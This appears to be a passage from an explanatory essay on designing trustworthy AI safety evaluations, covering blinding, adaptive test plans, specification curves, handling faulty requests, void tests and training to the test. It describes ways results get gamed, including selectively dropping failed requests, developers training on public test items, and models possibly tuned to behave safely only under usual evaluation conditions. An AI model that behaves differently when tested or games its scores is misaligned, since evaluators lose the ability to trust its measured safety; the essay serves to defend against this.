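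Physicists sometimes hide a result from themselves while they check for errors, a practice called blind analysis. Software might add a secret number to the measurement and remove it only when they have finished all corrections. They can then change the analysis after collecting data without knowing which way a change will move the result.

An AI evaluator can do something similar. Gringras removed signs of the model and harness from each answer and gave it a random label before passing it to the language-model judge. Someone deciding whether a request is faulty can read it without seeing the answer.

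Some decisions, such as whether a half-finished recipe counts as compliance, require reading the answers. If the threshold is zero, a reviewer who finds one clear compliance already knows that the model has failed. The evaluator could mix in answers from other models, including some known compliances, so that the reviewer can't tell how the tested model is doing. This blinding is imperfect, because a model's style may give it away and someone has to know which model wrote each answer. It also can't help an evaluator who learned the results before noticing that a decision was needed.

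### Plans that change by rule

Medical researchers run adaptive trials, in which they may stop early, add patients or drop a treatment depending on interim results. They write the rule for each change beforehand and calculate the risk of error for the whole plan.

The same approach can make the invented evaluation more efficient. Suppose the evaluator starts with 350 requests. The model passes if it refuses them all and fails if it complies with two or more. If it complies with exactly one, the evaluator sends 164 more requests, and the model passes only if it refuses all of those. A model with a true compliance rate of 1% passes at the first stage 3.0% of the time and at the second stage 2.0% of the time, for a total of 5.0%.

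A model with a rate of 0.1% fails this adaptive test about 9% of the time, close to the 8% for a single test of 473 requests with one compliance allowed. The adaptive test needs about 390 requests on average. The evaluator can react to a compliance without raising the false-pass rate because the calculation of that rate already accounts for the reaction.

Adaptive designs handle changes that a formula can describe. When results suggest a new question, an evaluator can register another study. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) did this in four studies of software that searches for a better harness by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score.

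In Xu and Chen's second study, two searched harnesses raised a model's accuracy on questions about ageing by 34 percentage points over its plain setting, to 54.0% and 54.5%. But giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. The registered hypotheses compared the harnesses only with the plain setting, so the comparison with a constant answer was descriptive. Xu and Chen then registered that comparison for their third study, which used other models and benchmarks. The searched harnesses passed it on a set of financial phrases.

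In the fourth study, the researchers failed to commit fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first run on the replication items. They therefore labelled all of that study's results descriptive, even though the omission may not have affected them. This strict penalty gives evaluators a good reason to follow the plan, and readers don't have to judge which missed steps were harmless.

### Running many analyses at once

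An evaluator who cannot defend one analysis over the others can run them all. To make a specification curve, the evaluator lists many defensible combinations of choices, applies each to the same data and shows the results in order of size. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on a particular combination.

Gringras's main curve covers 18 combinations of three benchmark selections, three model selections and two treatments of unreadable answers. The splitting harness lowered measured safety in all 18. In a wider exploratory curve, measured safety fell by a statistically significant amount in 233 of the 256 combinations that included this harness (91%). This is good evidence that the fall does not depend on those choices.

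But the curves cover few of the possible analyses. Gringras listed 29 choices and registered a plan for about 1,000 to 2,000 combinations. With only two options each, 29 choices would give about 537 million combinations. An author can therefore tune a curve by deciding which choices to vary.

Varying the analysis also cannot reveal a fault that every combination shares. In a side experiment, Gringras found a gap of 48 points between two commercial systems for building AI agents. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the answer, and it had counted the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as a choice. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. The specification curve had not revealed the error, which Gringras found by reading the answers.

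A specification curve also doesn't produce a verdict by itself. A model may pass under some combinations of choices and fail under others, as happened with Zhang's judge instructions, so the evaluator has to state beforehand how many combinations the model must pass under.

### Late changes that can only make a test stricter

A simpler safeguard is to accept a late change only if it makes passing harder, so that someone who wants a pass gains nothing by looking for faults after the run. For example, an evaluator who finds that the judge missed harmful answers can replace the judge, but one who thinks the judge was too harsh has to keep the original verdict.

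Stricter changes can make safe models fail. Suppose the evaluator adds a second judge that wrongly marks one refusal in 500 as compliance. A model that refuses all 299 requests would then fail about 45% of the time. Someone who wants an alarming result could keep adding judges until the model fails, so evaluators also need to publish their reason for a stricter change and report the original result beside the new one.

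The plan has to define "stricter" by its effect on the safety verdict, because in a test for dangerous capabilities, a lower score makes a model look safer.

Some corrections that make a test more lenient are right. An evaluator could apply them to the next test, on new requests, and keep the current verdict unchanged. This delays a safe model, which is reasonable when a false pass could cause serious harm but hard to justify when the harm would be minor.

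### Removing faulty requests after a run

Suppose the model complies with two of the 299 requests. The evaluator rereads both, decides they were harmless questions included by mistake, and removes them. The evaluator then reports that the model complied with none of 297 requests.

This can change the test substantially, even though it looks minor. If the evaluator could find a similar fault in 30% of all the requests, but looks for faults only where the model complied, then complying with any of those requests will never count against the model. The test effectively consists of the other 209 requests, because only those can make the model fail.

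| Share of requests the evaluator could call faulty | Requests that can still fail the model | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 5% |
| 10% | 269 | 7% |
| 20% | 239 | 9% |
| 30% | 209 | 12% |
| 50% | 150 | 22% |

The calculation assumes that the model complies equally often with both types of request. But models probably comply more often with ambiguous requests, so a larger share of the compliances would disappear. Some of those removals would be correct, but the evaluator cannot tell how many by reading only the failures.

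A fairer correction treats refusals and compliances alike:

1. The evaluator describes the fault in general terms, such as "asks only for information that is legal and safe to share".
2. A reviewer who has not seen any answers applies that description to all 299 requests.
3. The evaluator removes every request that fits, and replaces each with the next one from the original random draw.
4. The model answers the replacements under the same settings.
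5. The evaluator publishes the verdicts from before and after the correction.

Suppose the reviewer finds 18 faulty requests, including one of the two that the model complied with. The model still fails because one compliance remains. If the 18 had included both, the model would have refused all 281 remaining requests. It would then pass if it also refused the 18 replacements, which bring the test back to 299 valid requests.

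The reviewer should check the list even if the model passes. Otherwise, a model that passed the first time could benefit from faulty requests that any model would refuse. With 18 such requests in the list, a model with a 1% rate would pass up to 5.9% of the time instead of 5%.

These steps don't make the correction fully independent of the results. The evaluator started from two requests that the model complied with, and may describe the fault in words that happen to fit both. If the plan allows late changes only if they make the test stricter, the original failure stands and the corrected verdict is extra information. If the plan has no rule for faulty requests, the evaluator should label a corrected pass as exploratory and repeat the test with a new sample.

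### When the fixed test is wrong

Keeping an invalid test can do more harm than changing it. Suppose a bug in the harness cuts off the second half of every request, which contains the actual task. The model gives 299 harmless answers and passes. Publishing the plan in advance would only make this result look more trustworthy.

Repeating a test may not expose a fault in the software that runs it. Xu and Chen began their studies after an audit found that the software behind an earlier result had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. That result had held up on a second set of items, but the second run had the same fault and so could not reveal it. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced faults into their own software, repeating the run reproduced the distorted result in nine of the 20 cases they could assess.

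Evaluators can plan checks that would reveal some of these faults. Before the official run, they could send the 299 requests to a model known to comply often, and declare the test void if that model passes. They could also compare the text that reaches the model with the text in the list. Gringras did a similar check and found signs of the answer options in 75 of 150 questions entering the splitting harness, but in only eight of the 423 partial questions that reached the model's copies.

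A void test must not count as a pass. If the developer can release the model after a void test, someone who fears the model will fail has an incentive to find a fault in the test. The plan should specify, before anyone sees the score, what would make a test void and that the model counts as untested until a corrected evaluation is complete.

### Tests that developers can train for

The longer a public test stays the same, the more chances developers have to train for it. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in general, but with only 0.2% of those on a public list its developer trained it on. It would pass a test of 299 requests from that list about 55% of the time. It would pass a test of 299 new requests about once in 420 attempts.

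Developers can inflate a model's score without intending to. According to The Decoder's account of the SWE-bench audit, OpenAI found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. Repeatedly selecting changes by their score on the same items can also inflate scores. Xu and Chen cite an experiment by Hu and Tang in which software kept any change that improved its score on 16 items. Its final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on others. With 256 items, the difference was far smaller.

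Committing to a secret pool of items makes this kind of training harder, but most outsiders then can't check the items for faults. An evaluator could publish a random tenth of the pool for criticism and draw the official sample from the rest. Outsiders could then judge the quality of typical items without seeing those in the official sample.

Evaluators can also write new requests after the developer has submitted its model, so that the developer cannot have trained on them. But writers who know which model they are testing can make the requests easier or harder. To limit this, the plan can fix the number of requests in each category and the instructions for writers, and require that writers not be told the model's name.

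New items also make results harder to compare. An evaluator could run an older model on each new set to check whether the set was unusually easy, but 299 requests allow only a rough check. If the older model's true compliance rate were 1%, it would comply with about three requests per set on average, but could easily comply with none or six even if the sets were equally difficult. Reliable comparisons would need much larger sets, which take more work to write.

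Secret or newly written items are worth these drawbacks when developers have strong reasons to pass the test. A public set can still be useful alongside them, because a model that does much better on public requests than on new ones has probably learned the test.

Keeping requests secret or writing new ones does not help if a developer trains for the test's format. Gringras suggests that models may be tuned to behave safely in the conditions evaluators usually use, but could not test this without access to their training data. An evaluator can also vary the conditions, for instance by giving half of the new requests in chat and half inside a harness chosen at random from a published list. The plan would fix the list and the method of choosing, and the developer would not learn which harness was chosen until after the test.
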